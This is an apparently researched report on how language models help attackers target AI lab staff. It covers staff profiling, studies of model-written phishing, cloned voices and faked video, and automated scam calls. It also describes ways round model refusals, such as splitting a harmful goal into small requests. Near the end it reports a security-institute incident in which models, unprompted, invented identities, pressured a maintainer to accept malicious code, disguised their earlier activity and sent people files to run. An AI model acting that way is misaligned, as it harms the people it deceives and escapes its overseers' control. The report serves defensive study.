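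The comparison emails were also easy to beat. The real phishing emails came from a database of reports, so at least one person had already recognized them as phishing. The legitimate emails came from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and may well look odd to a stranger today. The study shows that a model can write a plausible pretext from a dozen posts, but it doesn't show how the account's owner would react.

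### Linking colleagues and guessing at access

People who write papers together, contribute to the same code or appear on the same panel probably know each other. Earlier software could count shared papers, but a language model can also read an acknowledgement or a post thanking a team and infer who manages whom. An attacker can use these links to choose whose name would make a message convincing.

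Ranking people by access is the weakest step. A model can guess that an engineer who gives talks about large training runs has more useful access than a recruiter, and it will often be right. But the lab sets access rights internally, and they needn't follow job titles. The few operations and legal staff who may hold emergency access would probably rank near the bottom. None of these studies tested this step, which would be hard to do because researchers would need a company's internal access records to check the answers.

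A map built from public information will over-represent people with a public profile. This makes it useful to a spy who wants research methods, since a paper's author list is close to a list of the people who understand the method and may be working on its successor. The map is much less useful to a spy who wants the model weights, because the people who administer storage and permissions have little reason to publish.

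### How wrong is the map?

Some of the errors occur because people share a name. Heiding and colleagues found that 88 per cent of their automated profiles were accurate and useful, 8 per cent described the right person but contained little of use, and 4 per cent described somebody else. Their participants had supplied their university and field, which helped distinguish people with common names. Knowing that a target works at a particular lab helps an attacker in a similar way. If the same rates held for the invented lab, about 80 of its 2,000 profiles would describe the wrong person.

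Models also invent people and mix up their details. When Kim and colleagues asked Claude for professors without giving it web access, it produced 1,384 names, of which 795 were right. With access to search results, it invented less but confused professors' contact details, because the short excerpts often ran several people's details together. The agents did best when they could open the pages themselves.

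Nobody has a good estimate of how often language models invent information in a realistic investigation. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that more than twenty named invented information as a concern. Only one had measured it from start to finish in a system built for this kind of work, and it reported a rate of 4 per cent under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce.

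Some errors come from sources that are out of date. A job title can be wrong a month after someone writes it, and a paper shows where its authors worked when they wrote it. A model can compare dates, but it usually can't tell from public information that someone left last week.

These errors give a lab limited protection against an attacker who wants to approach only ten people, because the model can produce a rough shortlist for a person to check. Heiding and colleagues needed about a minute to review an email that required no changes, and correcting the background information took about another minute on average. Checking twenty shortlisted people properly might take an afternoon. Errors are a much bigger obstacle to an attacker who wants to write to all two thousand staff without reading anything first, because dozens of recipients would get a message plainly meant for somebody else.

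### What can a lab take down?

A lab can't recall a published paper, since readers, libraries and other websites keep copies. The same is true of many forum posts. In 2023, Staab and colleagues used Reddit comments posted between 2012 and 2016 from a public archive, and Lermen and colleagues also used archived copies of Reddit. An employee who deletes an old account today may remove it from the live site but leave archived copies that an attacker can still use.

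Removing obvious personal details from a text partly protects the writer's privacy. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their study through a commercial anonymisation tool that deleted details such as places, ages and organisations. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.0 to 43.9 per cent on the most openly stated attributes, but only from 69.2 to 61.5 per cent on the most subtle ones. GPT-4 could still infer where about 55 per cent of people lived, although the tool was supposed to have removed every mention of a location.

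Public information about the present is easier to control. A lab can stop publishing team pages, keep descriptions of internal tools out of its job advertisements, list authors without naming their teams, and ask suppliers not to announce what they do for it. The existing map then slowly goes out of date as people join, leave and change roles. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the agents found much less about students who had disclosed less, which suggests that publishing less has some effect. It is probably most worthwhile for staff with sensitive access and little public presence so far. It would achieve almost nothing for a well-known researcher, and the lab could lose researchers if it asked them to give up credit for their work.

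Website owners and AI developers can slow this mapping. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit bulk downloads and detect automated collection, but they doubt that AI developers can block the remaining steps, because each looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Refusals have also been unreliable. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o and Claude collected professors' contact details, but Gemini refused. An attacker needs only one model that complies, and can run an open-weight model privately if every commercial service refuses.

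A lab could also add false information. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested AI agents for this work only when nobody was trying to mislead them. A lab might create a fictitious engineer with a plausible profile and a real mailbox. Nobody would have a genuine reason to write to that engineer, so a tailored message would be a sign that somebody was mapping the staff. This seems to take little effort, though a careful operator who checks the shortlist by hand might notice the decoy.

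Labs can use the same methods to map their own workforce. A security team can then compare the list of employees an outsider would rank highest with the lab's access records, which the attacker doesn't have. Employees who rank high on that list and also have extensive access should be among the first to get stronger protection.

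## Do messages written by language models deceive more people?

A model that has profiled a lab's staff can also write a tailored email to each of them. In the largest experiment on such emails, the models' emails got more clicks than generic ones, but a skilled person who spent seven minutes on each email did more than twice as well as the models. An attacker who used to send everybody the same email therefore gains a good deal by switching to a model. One who used to write each email by hand gets fewer clicks but saves almost all of the work.

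Most of these experiments report a click rate, the share of delivered test messages whose link the recipient opens. Opening a link doesn't in itself give an attacker access. Click rates also depend heavily on who gets the messages and what they expect, which is a large part of why one experiment found 10 per cent and another 54 per cent for what sounds like the same attack.

### An experiment on a whole university

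The best evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which Czybik, Kouam and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. They sent test emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students.

The researchers found public information linked to 4,010 of the employees' email addresses and none for the other 3,731. A model can't tailor an email to somebody it knows nothing about, so those 3,731 people got only generic emails. Half of them received an email written by a person, and the other half received one written by GPT-4o.

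The researchers randomly picked 100 of the 4,010 people with public information to get emails that a person had tailored. They divided the rest into three groups of about 1,300 by the length of the profile that a model had compiled on each person. In each group, 200 randomly chosen people got a generic email as a control. The remaining 3,310 people across the three groups got an email that a model had tailored to them.

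Several small open-weight models extracted information about each recipient from the first five search results, compiled a profile, chose a suitable sender from a list of invented outsiders and wrote the tailored email. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a single graphics card. The researchers used local models partly because a careful attacker would do the same. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the 100 comparison emails using the same list of senders, spending five minutes reading about each recipient and two minutes writing.

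A week before the emails began, the university told its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, gave them links to training material, and asked them to delete anything suspicious without clicking. This probably lowered the click rates, since in an earlier experiment that Czybik and colleagues cite, people who had received no warning clicked more often.

The university also exempted the emails from its spam filter, which could have raised the number of clicks. But when the researchers tested the university's commercial filter on 3,949 of their emails, it flagged only one, so the exemption probably made little difference. A filter could still have blocked later emails from the same invented senders once somebody had noticed the pattern.

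Generic emails drew clicks from 3.7 per cent of recipients when a model wrote them and 4.1 per cent when a person did. For tailored emails, the rates were 10.0 per cent for the models and 24.2 per cent for the person.

That last figure comes from only 24 clicks on 99 delivered emails, so the writer's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 34 per cent. Even the bottom of that range is well above 10 per cent, so this writer does seem to have beaten the models. It is harder to say whether another expert would do as well.

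The headline comparison between tailored and generic emails makes the models look better than the evidence supports. The paper reports that tailoring multiplied the click rate by 2.74, but *AI Goes Phishing*, a 2026 summary from BIFOLD, the institute where some of the researchers work, gives 2.4. The higher figure seems to include tailored emails written by a person as well as those written by the models. Both figures also compare different groups, because tailored emails went only to people about whom public information was available, while most generic emails went to people without any. Some people in the second group may have left or rarely used their accounts, and about a sixth of the emails to that group never arrived.

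The control groups allow a fairer comparison. Among people with public information about them, the share of emails sent that led to a click was 10.0 per cent for the models' tailored emails, 6.0 per cent for the model's generic email and 4.7 per cent for the person's generic email. On these figures, tailoring by a model a little less than doubled the click rate. The gap is larger than chance would normally produce, but the control groups had only 600 people, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

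Some of the remaining gain may come from the subject of the emails. The generic emails were about a password and a staff survey, while the tailored ones were mostly about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations. The generic email written by a person also resembled the university's previous phishing exercises. To isolate the effect of tailoring, the researchers would have needed to send some people the same kind of academic invitation without personal details.

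The models produced 4,010 emails in about 50 hours on one graphics card, for roughly $120 including web searches, or $0.03 per email. The human writer needed 11 hours and 40 minutes to produce 100. This works out to about 30 cents per click for the models' emails, compared with about half an hour of skilled work per click for the human writer's.

Half an hour per click is little time for a state operator who writes to fewer than ten people, as in the known approaches to OpenAI staff and AI policy experts. The savings from using a model matter more to somebody who wants to write to thousands of people or who has no skilled writer.

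### Why did people with more public information click less?

Czybik and colleagues found that people with the longest profiles clicked on tailored emails least often, even though a longer profile gives a model more to work with. The click rate for tailored emails was 12.7 per cent in the group with the shortest profiles, 12.1 per cent in the middle group and 6.3 per cent in the group with the longest. Generic emails got 5.3 to 5.6 per cent in that last group, so tailoring added almost nothing there.

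The researchers attribute this to the models making poor use of the extra material. They compared the words in the web pages, the profiles and the finished emails. When a model had only a few facts, it tended to repeat them directly, which produced a short email about something the recipient really did. When it had a lot of material, it paraphrased more, left out specific details and drifted to other topics. In the group with the longest profiles, 70 per cent of the emails shared few or none of their most frequent words with the profile, compared with 65 per cent for the shortest profiles and 62 per cent for the middle group.

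This is plausible, but the measurements only weakly support it. The difference between 70 and 65 per cent is small compared with the halving of the click rate. The typical share of a profile's words that reached the email was almost the same, at 0.17 for the longest profiles and 0.18 for the others. A short email will also tend to leave out a larger share of a longer profile, even if the model writes well.

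The recipients may also have differed. People with long public profiles are often senior academics, who may get dubious conference invitations every week and have learned to ignore them. The control groups are some evidence against this. With both generic emails combined, between 5 and 7 per cent of recipients clicked in each of the three groups, so people with long profiles don't seem to have been more cautious in general. But someone can be wary of flattering invitations and still fall for a notice about a password.

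It matters which explanation is right, because a better model would probably make better use of a long profile but might still not deceive a professor who is used to receiving invitations. In a small trial with consenting volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models. The human writer had access to the same kind of web pages and got 24.2 per cent from a random mix of recipients, which suggests the information was useful to someone who knew what to pick. A lab probably shouldn't count on its best-known researchers being hard to deceive.

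### Why did another experiment find 54 per cent?

The much higher figure comes from *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, who posted a first version in 2024 and published the paper in a journal in June 2026. They used the profiling tool described earlier, which produced accurate and useful profiles in 88 per cent of cases.

The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and email lists at universities, and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation. The volunteers stated their affiliation and field and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". The researchers did not tell them that the emails would be phishing tests or that anyone would record their clicks. They then randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups of about 25.

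The control group got a reworked piece of ordinary spam, and 12 per cent clicked. The click rate was 54 per cent for both emails by human experts and fully automated emails, and 56 per cent for emails that a model had written and a person could correct. Because the groups were small, the true rate for the fully automated emails could be from about 35 to 70 per cent.

The tie between experts and models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experts wrote a single email about a research project broad enough to interest almost everybody in the sample, while the model wrote a different email for each person. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' approach probably wouldn't work as well on a larger and more varied group.

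An error also changed how the link appeared in 11 of the experts' 24 emails, and oddly, 72 per cent of the people who received those clicked. The rate for the other 13 was about 38 per cent, though 13 emails are too few to show much. The university experiment is a better test of a model against an expert, since its human writer did tailor every email, but it used much weaker models.

The 54 per cent and the 10 per cent are not comparable, for several reasons:

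- The volunteers had signed up for emails from strangers, whereas the university had just told its employees not to click on anything suspicious.
- The volunteers had told the researchers their affiliation and field, whereas the university employees had supplied nothing.
- The volunteers' emails came mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-4o doing the research. Both were far more capable than the small local models.
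- Many volunteers were students, and an email about a research opportunity may well be more attractive to a student than to an administrator.

Even the reworked spam had a click rate of 12 per cent among the volunteers, about three times the rate for generic emails at the university. This suggests the volunteers were more inclined to click before any tailoring. Rates also vary widely between workplaces. Czybik and colleagues cite a study by Weinz and colleagues in which model-written emails had a rate above 30 per cent, particularly in smaller companies, without being tailored to individuals.

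People nonetheless repeat the 54 per cent figure as though it described real attacks. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model-written phishing, cites industry reports that AI-enabled phishing operations reach click rates of up to 54 per cent, compared with roughly 12 per cent for traditional campaigns. Heiding and colleagues got the same two numbers from their volunteers. The survey doesn't give the origin of the industry figures, so the match could be a coincidence, though that would be surprising.

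The experiment is more informative about the labour involved. Doing the whole job by hand, including the research, took the researchers about 34 minutes per target. Checking and correcting the tool's work took less than three minutes. Full automation took no human time per email and cost about four cents, close to the three cents in the university experiment even though the models were stronger. These figures exclude the roughly 260 hours the researchers estimate it took to build the tool.

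The human corrections seem to have made very little difference to the click rate, which was nearly the same as without human help. People changed the text of 48 per cent of the emails in that group, but three-quarters of those changes were minor, such as replacing a word or two. An attacker who targets many people would have little reason to pay for the checking, except to catch the few profiles that describe the wrong person.

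The models showed signs of improving. The researchers judged that 71 per cent of the 2024 emails needed no changes, up from 25 per cent of those from 2023. In an earlier experiment with 112 participants, run by a team that included some of the same researchers, GPT-4's emails had a success rate of at most 44 per cent, while human-written ones reached up to 79 per cent, according to a summary by Czybik and colleagues. By 2024 the gap had disappeared, at least for the kind of volunteers and expert-written emails tested. All these groups were small, so the evidence is only suggestive.

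### Does the sender matter more than the writing?

In the university experiment, the tailored emails came from strangers at other institutions. An attacker who has taken over one account can write as a colleague, which security researchers call lateral phishing. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 9,129 employees of a large university. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote emails for three situations, and the emails bypassed the university's filters.

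Across three situations, 12.2 per cent of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails and 10.9 per cent on the professional's. The rates were 21.3 and 21.7 per cent when the email seemed to come from the recipient's own supervisor, 10.3 and 6.7 per cent when it seemed to come from an official university address and concerned an upcoming event, and 4.8 and 4.5 per cent when it was an offer from an unfamiliar colleague.

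The situation used in the email therefore changed the click rate more than fourfold, but whether GPT-4 or the professional wrote it usually made very little difference. GPT-4 did clearly better only with the event. However, the researchers made a tie more likely by adjusting the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation. The experiment therefore mostly compares the quality of the prose, and GPT-4's was already about as good as a professional's.

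Most of the advantage of an email from a supervisor comes from the relationship, which a model can't supply. The attacker has to take over the supervisor's account or imitate it convincingly. In a questionnaire, 34 of the deceived employees rated the internal address 4.77 out of 5 on average as a reason for trusting the email, compared with 3.43 for the urgency of the request. This makes the first stolen account at a lab more dangerous than its access rights alone would make it, whether or not the attacker uses a model.

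Bethany and colleagues also measured how many people entered sign-in details on the page the emails linked to. Of those who received GPT-4's emails, 5.4 per cent did so, compared with 4.8 per cent for the professional's. Across both sets of emails, about 44 per cent of the people who clicked went on to enter their details, but this share varied with the apparent sender. It was about half when the email seemed to come from a supervisor and under a quarter when it seemed to come from an unfamiliar colleague.

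Technical staff were no better at resisting the emails. Of the 201 people in IT and information security, 27 (13.4 per cent) clicked and 10 (5.0 per cent) entered their details, close to the average for the whole university. The group is small, but of all the groups in these experiments, it is the most similar to the people who look after a lab's accounts and machines. The result gives a lab no reason to assume that technical staff will recognise a good phishing email.

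### When do personal details help?

The university experiment suggests that more information doesn't automatically make an email more convincing. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (September 2026) examined the effect of personal details more directly in *Engineered Persuasion*. They recruited 180 working adults in the United States and asked each for their employer, job title, some of their duties, a colleague's first name and a project they shared with that colleague. GPT-4o then wrote emails at four levels of detail. The least detailed emails used only the employer's name, and each further level added more of the participant's answers.

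The participants saw the emails in a survey and knew that they were fake. The share who said they would open the link was 31.9 per cent at the lowest level, about 36 per cent at the two middle levels and 43.0 per cent at the highest. Only the highest level differed clearly from the lowest, and only its emails mentioned a colleague and a real project, which are harder for an attacker to discover than an employer or a job title.

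The absolute figures are a poor guide to real inboxes, where people aren't told that an email is fake. The participants' explanations are more useful. About a third of their comments on personal details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One participant objected to an email about lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans". GPT-4o made mistakes about what participants' jobs involved even though they had supplied accurate information about those jobs. An attacker working from a public profile, with its errors and gaps, would presumably make more such mistakes.

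Participants were also suspicious when a message came through the wrong channel. Of 62 comments on this point, 58 were negative, often because the participant expected a phone call or a message in the company's chat system instead. How a team communicates is rarely public, so a spy who reads a researcher's papers can learn what she works on but probably not whether her team shares files by email.

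More detailed emails also made participants less likely to say they would report them. Among answers that did not choose to open the link, the share that chose to report the email fell from 37 per cent at the lowest level of detail to 28 per cent at the highest, and the share that chose simply to delete it rose from 14 to 20 per cent. If people behave this way at work, tailoring gives an attacker a second advantage that click rates don't measure, because a security team doesn't learn about emails that recipients delete without reporting.

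### Can a model build the fake website too?

A convincing email may lead to a fake sign-in page, which someone has to build. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Tegawende (2026) asked 40 coding agents (models that write and run software on their own) to copy a real website from a picture. Each agent got five differently worded requests, which produced 200 sets of code.

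The researchers counted an attempt as a success if the code ran and displayed a page without human repairs. Of the 37 models with listed results, 21 succeeded at least once and nine succeeded every time. None took more than about fifteen minutes on average. Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3 refused the task.

The researchers then compared a screenshot of each working copy with the original, pixel by pixel. Three of OpenAI's models scored above 90 per cent, and no other company's model scored above 31 per cent. But the most similar copy was set to 100 per cent and the least similar to zero, so a high score doesn't mean the copy was nearly perfect. A small shift in the layout could also lower the score of a page that most people would find convincing. The study didn't test the copies on people, so it can't show whether any of them would have deceived someone.

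It does show that an attacker no longer needs programming skills to produce a working page in minutes. This matters most for amateurs, because the state operators in the published cases already used relay phishing or device code phishing, which needs no copied website.

### What has nobody measured?

| Study | People | Setting | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university employees | Real inboxes, with a warning beforehand and no spam filter | Local models of up to 14 billion parameters; GPT-4o for one generic email | Clicks: 3.7% and 4.1% generic, 10.0% tailored by models, 24.2% tailored by a person |
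| Heiding and colleagues | 101 volunteers | Real inboxes; volunteers expected marketing emails | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Clicks: 12% control, 54% experts, 54% automated, 56% automated with human help |
| Bethany and colleagues | 9,129 university employees | Real inboxes; emails seemed internal and bypassed filters | GPT-4 | Clicks: 12.2% model, 10.9% professional; sign-in details entered: 5.4% and 4.8% |
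| Francia and colleagues | 180 US workers | Survey; participants knew the emails were fake | GPT-4o | Stated intention to click: 31.9% with least detail, 43.0% with most |
| Malloy and Tegawende | None | Copies of a website | 40 coding agents | 21 of 37 listed models produced a working copy; two refused |

None of these experiments involved the staff of a frontier lab. University employees are a reasonable stand-in for researchers who publish and are used to hearing from strangers, but a lab's staff may know more about what models can do and get more security training. That could make them harder to deceive, but they are also busy and want to be helpful, like other people. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger, so a lab would have to measure its own click rate.

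The models in the email experiments are all old. Czybik and colleagues treat their human writer's 24.2 per cent as an upper limit on what more advanced models could achieve. This seems doubtful, because one person achieved it in seven minutes per email, and a current model can read far more than five web pages and revise its draft many times for a few cents. But nobody has run the same experiment with a newer model. Newer models may refuse more often, although Heiding and colleagues found it easy to get around refusals in 2024.

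All the field experiments tested a single email with a link in it, so their click rates don't measure how many people would trust a correspondent after two weeks of sensible messages. The hackers who targeted AI policy experts in July 2026 held the link back until somebody replied. A model can keep up such conversations with many people at once, and this may be where it helps an attacker most, since long conversations take up a lot of a skilled person's time. Researchers have started to study conversational phishing, which is the subject of six of the 56 studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed.

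The biggest omission in these studies is whether deceiving someone gives the attacker access. Heiding and colleagues wanted to estimate how often a click leads to a payoff for the attacker, but found no credible figures and used conversion rates from legitimate online marketing, which range from 0.6 to 7.9 per cent. Those rates describe how often visitors to a website buy something, and there is no particular reason to expect them to apply to an engineer's account at an AI lab. Bethany and colleagues measured whether people submitted their sign-in details, but a correct password alone won't get an attacker into an account that also requires phishing-resistant authentication.

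## Can faked voices, video and identities pass as real people?

An engineer who gets an odd email from a colleague can check it by phone or on their next video call. Both checks are reliable only if voices and faces are hard to imitate, and those of strangers, at least, no longer are. In recent tests, listeners usually accepted a copied voice as the original speaker, and people recognised only about half of the newest AI-generated videos as fake. In the best-known real cases, however, the fake was short and one-sided, and it often failed when somebody asked a question or checked with the office.

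### How software copies a voice

Developers train a speech generator on recordings of many people, so it learns how voices differ as well as how words sound. To copy a new voice, the generator converts a short recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, then speaks any text in a voice that fits those numbers. A related method, voice conversion, keeps a live speaker's words and changes only the voice, which lets an impostor hold a conversation.

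AI can copy a voice from a very short recording. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, copied 220 voices from two recorded prompts per person, and the clips in their study averaged about five seconds. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, copied the voices of 100 public figures using excerpts from YouTube interviews and podcasts, which averaged about twelve seconds each.

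An hour-long podcast contains 300 excerpts of that length, so an executive who has given a single interview or a researcher whose conference talk is online can't do much to prevent their voice from being copied. Staff who never speak in public are harder to copy.

Faking a voice is also cheap. Barrington and colleagues recount that a political consultant paid a magician $150 to make the fake audio of President Biden that reached New Hampshire voters by phone in January 2024. The magician used a service that costs as little as $5 a month.

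However good the copied voice is, an impostor can get caught out by not knowing what two colleagues agreed yesterday, or that they always speak Polish to each other.

### Can people hear the difference?

People seem to be worse at judging whether a voice belongs to a particular person than at judging whether it is human. An impostor who poses as a colleague mainly needs to fool listeners about identity.

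Barrington and colleagues played pairs of voice clips to 304 people, without mentioning AI, and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The typical listener said yes for 83 per cent of pairs that combined a real voice with its AI copy. The figure was 100 per cent for two real clips of one speaker and 11 per cent for clips of two different people with similar voices. Another 300 people, who knew that some voices were artificial, correctly identified 61 per cent of the copies and 67 per cent of the real voices.

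Tang and Groh got a result that looks much better for the defender, but copying accounts for only about ten percentage points of it. Their listeners took a copy and a real recording for two different people in 41 per cent of responses, but they also did so in 31 per cent of responses when both recordings were real and came from the same person on different occasions. People sound different in different rooms and moods, and a listener who doesn't know the speaker can't tell this variation from a flaw in the copy. In 78 per cent of trials, the listener failed to identify the speaker.

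Knowing each other's voices might help colleagues detect a fake. Earlier research that Tang and Groh cite found that people match familiar voices more accurately. But it also found that listeners are less likely to mistake two recordings of the same speaker for two people when they know the voice, so a colleague might blame a slightly odd copy on a cold or a bad line. None of these studies tested people on their coworkers' voices.

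*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) is the largest recent study of whether people can tell human voices from generated ones. In an online game, 1,768 people judged real clips and fakes from 138 speech generators. They correctly identified 71 per cent of the fakes and 64 per cent of the real clips. In a 2021 version of the game, both figures were about 73 per cent. Müller and Choong conclude that people haven't become worse at spotting fakes but have become more suspicious of real speech.

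That may be true, but the genuine clips came from different collections in the two years, so the recordings could explain some of the change. The stable average is also misleading because it mixes old and new generators. Players recognised only 61 per cent of fakes from commercial services, and an attacker has no reason to use an older generator.

The players' suspicion of real clips points to a practical problem for a lab, because half the clips in the game were fake, whereas nearly every call an employee gets is genuine. An employee who judged a thousand calls as the players did, with one fake among them, would doubt about 360 real callers and still have a fair chance of missing the fake.

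In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), listeners heard the openings of simulated scam calls and correctly classified only 37.5 per cent as human or AI, which is worse than guessing. The study had 22 listeners, 16 clips and two human speakers, so a few unusual recordings could have produced this result. Its account of how people decided is more useful. They listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written the same "ums" and hesitations into the scripts for the people and the AI. Listening for robotic speech is an outdated way for employees to detect AI callers.

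Paying closer attention doesn't seem to help people spot fake voices much either. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), people judged voices correctly 68 per cent of the time when they only listened and 66 per cent when they also had a second task. Accuracy rose to 75 per cent when a video accompanied the voice, but participants did that test last, so practice may have helped.

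### Can people recognise a fake face?

Fake video comes in two main forms. In a live face swap, an impostor sits in front of a camera and software replaces his face as he moves and talks. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes one public photograph, a consumer graphics card and a few minutes of preparation. A video generator instead creates the whole scene, including the person, the room and the lighting.

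Viewers now often mistake generated video for real footage. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) showed people silent five-second clips of someone speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. Viewers correctly identified 52.6 per cent of the generated clips and 76.0 per cent of the real ones. Viewers identified 74.5 and 69.8 per cent of the fakes in two slightly older collections. But the open-source generators in the study took between 3 and 33 minutes on a powerful processor to make one five-second clip. At that speed, an attacker could play a prepared video in a meeting but couldn't generate video answers to questions in real time.

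People also can't tell when they have been deceived. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants correctly identified 72 per cent of deepfake videos and 79 per cent of real ones, and were equally confident about both. For still photographs, such as the portrait on a professional profile, *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reports that in many earlier studies untrained people did little better than chance at spotting high-quality fakes.

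All of these people watched recordings, and none of them was under pressure from an apparent superior. In a live conversation, a fake colleague would be easier to detect because it would have to react to interruptions and remember last week's meeting. Pressure from an apparent superior, however, would help the attacker.

### The video call at Arup

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected phishing until joining a video call with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25 million, and learned of the fraud only after checking with head office.

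Hong Kong police described the case in February without naming the company. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. It also said its internal systems had not been breached, so the fraud depended entirely on deceiving an employee with the authority to send money.

Police investigators believed that the fraudsters in the Arup call had prepared the video in advance from public recordings, and that the people on screen gave orders without really conversing with the employee. If so, the call wasn't a real-time face swap, although Firc and colleagues cite it as evidence of that threat. Prerecorded video would have been enough, because an employee who is listening to several senior people may well say very little.

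The case is good evidence that seeing a person's face can override a correct suspicion about a message. It is weaker evidence that an attacker could keep up a long technical discussion with an engineer while impersonating someone the engineer knows well.

### Messages from officials who never sent them

In May 2025, the FBI warned that someone had been impersonating senior US officials since April in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former officials. After some friendly conversation, the impostor suggested switching to a different messaging app and sent a link designed to take over the target's account. The impostor could then use that account to deceive the target's contacts.

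The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that people who knew the White House chief of staff had received calls and texts from someone claiming to be her. Some who heard the voice thought it sounded like hers. They became suspicious because the caller asked questions about the president that she could have answered herself, and the calls didn't come from her number.

In July, the State Department warned its diplomats that someone had posed as Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the messaging app Signal. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voice messages for at least two of them. A US official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and weren't very sophisticated. The department didn't identify the impostor, and it's unclear from press reports who first noticed the impersonation.

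The voice mattered less in these cases than one might expect. The impostor in the FBI case used it to start a conversation, then relied on an ordinary malicious link. A voice message is also easier to fake than a live call, because the recipient can't interrupt it. Rubio and the chief of staff are about as exposed as anyone can be, because there are so many hours of their recorded speech to copy, yet the impostors still gave themselves away or failed.

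### Can software catch what people miss?

The voice detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5 per cent of the time, far more often than the players. But they built it themselves and trained it partly on public data. The test clips also came from public collections, so the training data probably included fakes from some of the same generators. The detector's accuracy fell to about 84 per cent on fakes from two newer families of generator. One of the authors works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech.

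Video detectors do much worse on fakes that their developers didn't anticipate. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors with a score that measures how often a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video. Guessing would score 50 and a perfect detector 100. The detectors scored between 76 and 94 on an established collection of face swaps and talking faces, but only between 44 and 70 on a new set of generated videos.

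This test put the detectors at a disadvantage because their developers had trained all nine on a 2019 collection of face manipulations, which contains no fully generated scenes. A product retrained every month would probably do better. The attacker still has the easier job, because new generators appear all the time and the detector's developers have to collect examples of each one. Both detectors that analyse motion did especially badly on videos from commercial generators.

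Defenders can also make face swaps easier to detect by asking the person on camera to perform gestures. Firc and colleagues had six volunteers record 108 sessions, 36 of them genuine and 72 with a live face swap from one of two public tools. In each session, the volunteer sat still for two seconds, then performed gestures in random order, such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face. On the same scale from 50 to 100, an existing detector scored 87.8 on the still segment and 98.8 on the gestures. Gestures also took about a second longer to complete in the face-swapped sessions.

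The common advice to ask a suspicious caller to pass a hand in front of their face did badly. It is based on older face swaps, which broke down when something covered the face. One of the two tools had a setting designed to handle this, and against that tool the detector scored 84.0 with a covered face and 91.0 with a still one. A lab that trains its staff to ask for this gesture may be giving them false reassurance. Turning the head looked better, but the study was too small to be sure.

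The complete system missed two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. It was tested in favourable conditions, with a good camera and daylight, whereas a real video call compresses the picture and may lose details a detector needs. Even in those conditions, it rejected one genuine session in nine, a rate too high for everyday meetings. That rate might be acceptable in a remote job interview or when somebody asks to have their account restored, because a person wrongly rejected would only need a second check. When a colleague makes an unusual request, staff can call back on a number the company already holds, which works however good the fake is.

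### What happens when the model does the talking?

A human impostor can make only one call at a time. An attacker can remove that limit by connecting a speech recogniser, a language model and a voice generator to a phone line. The recogniser transcribes what the target says, the language model writes a reply and the voice generator speaks it.

In 2024, researchers built ViKing, a system that makes automated scam calls, and tested it on 240 people. Bhatti and colleagues say it extracted sensitive information at substantial rates, and some participants disclosed it even though the researchers had warned them about scam calls. However, the participants were playing employees of an invented company, so they had no real secrets to protect. A second system, ScamAgent, keeps track of a long conversation and splits a harmful goal into smaller requests, which helps it get past a model's safeguards.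 Both projects show that automated calls are feasible, but neither measures how often an engineer at a lab would believe one.

The August 2026 *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes models that made up identities and used them to deceive real people, although nobody had asked for any deception.

The models had to solve a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network, for example by finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most they could do. It didn't tell them to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to treat the intended route as impossible.

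In ten of the 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious were part of one long effort by Mythos 5 to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people messages and files that it intended them, or their AI coding tools, to run.

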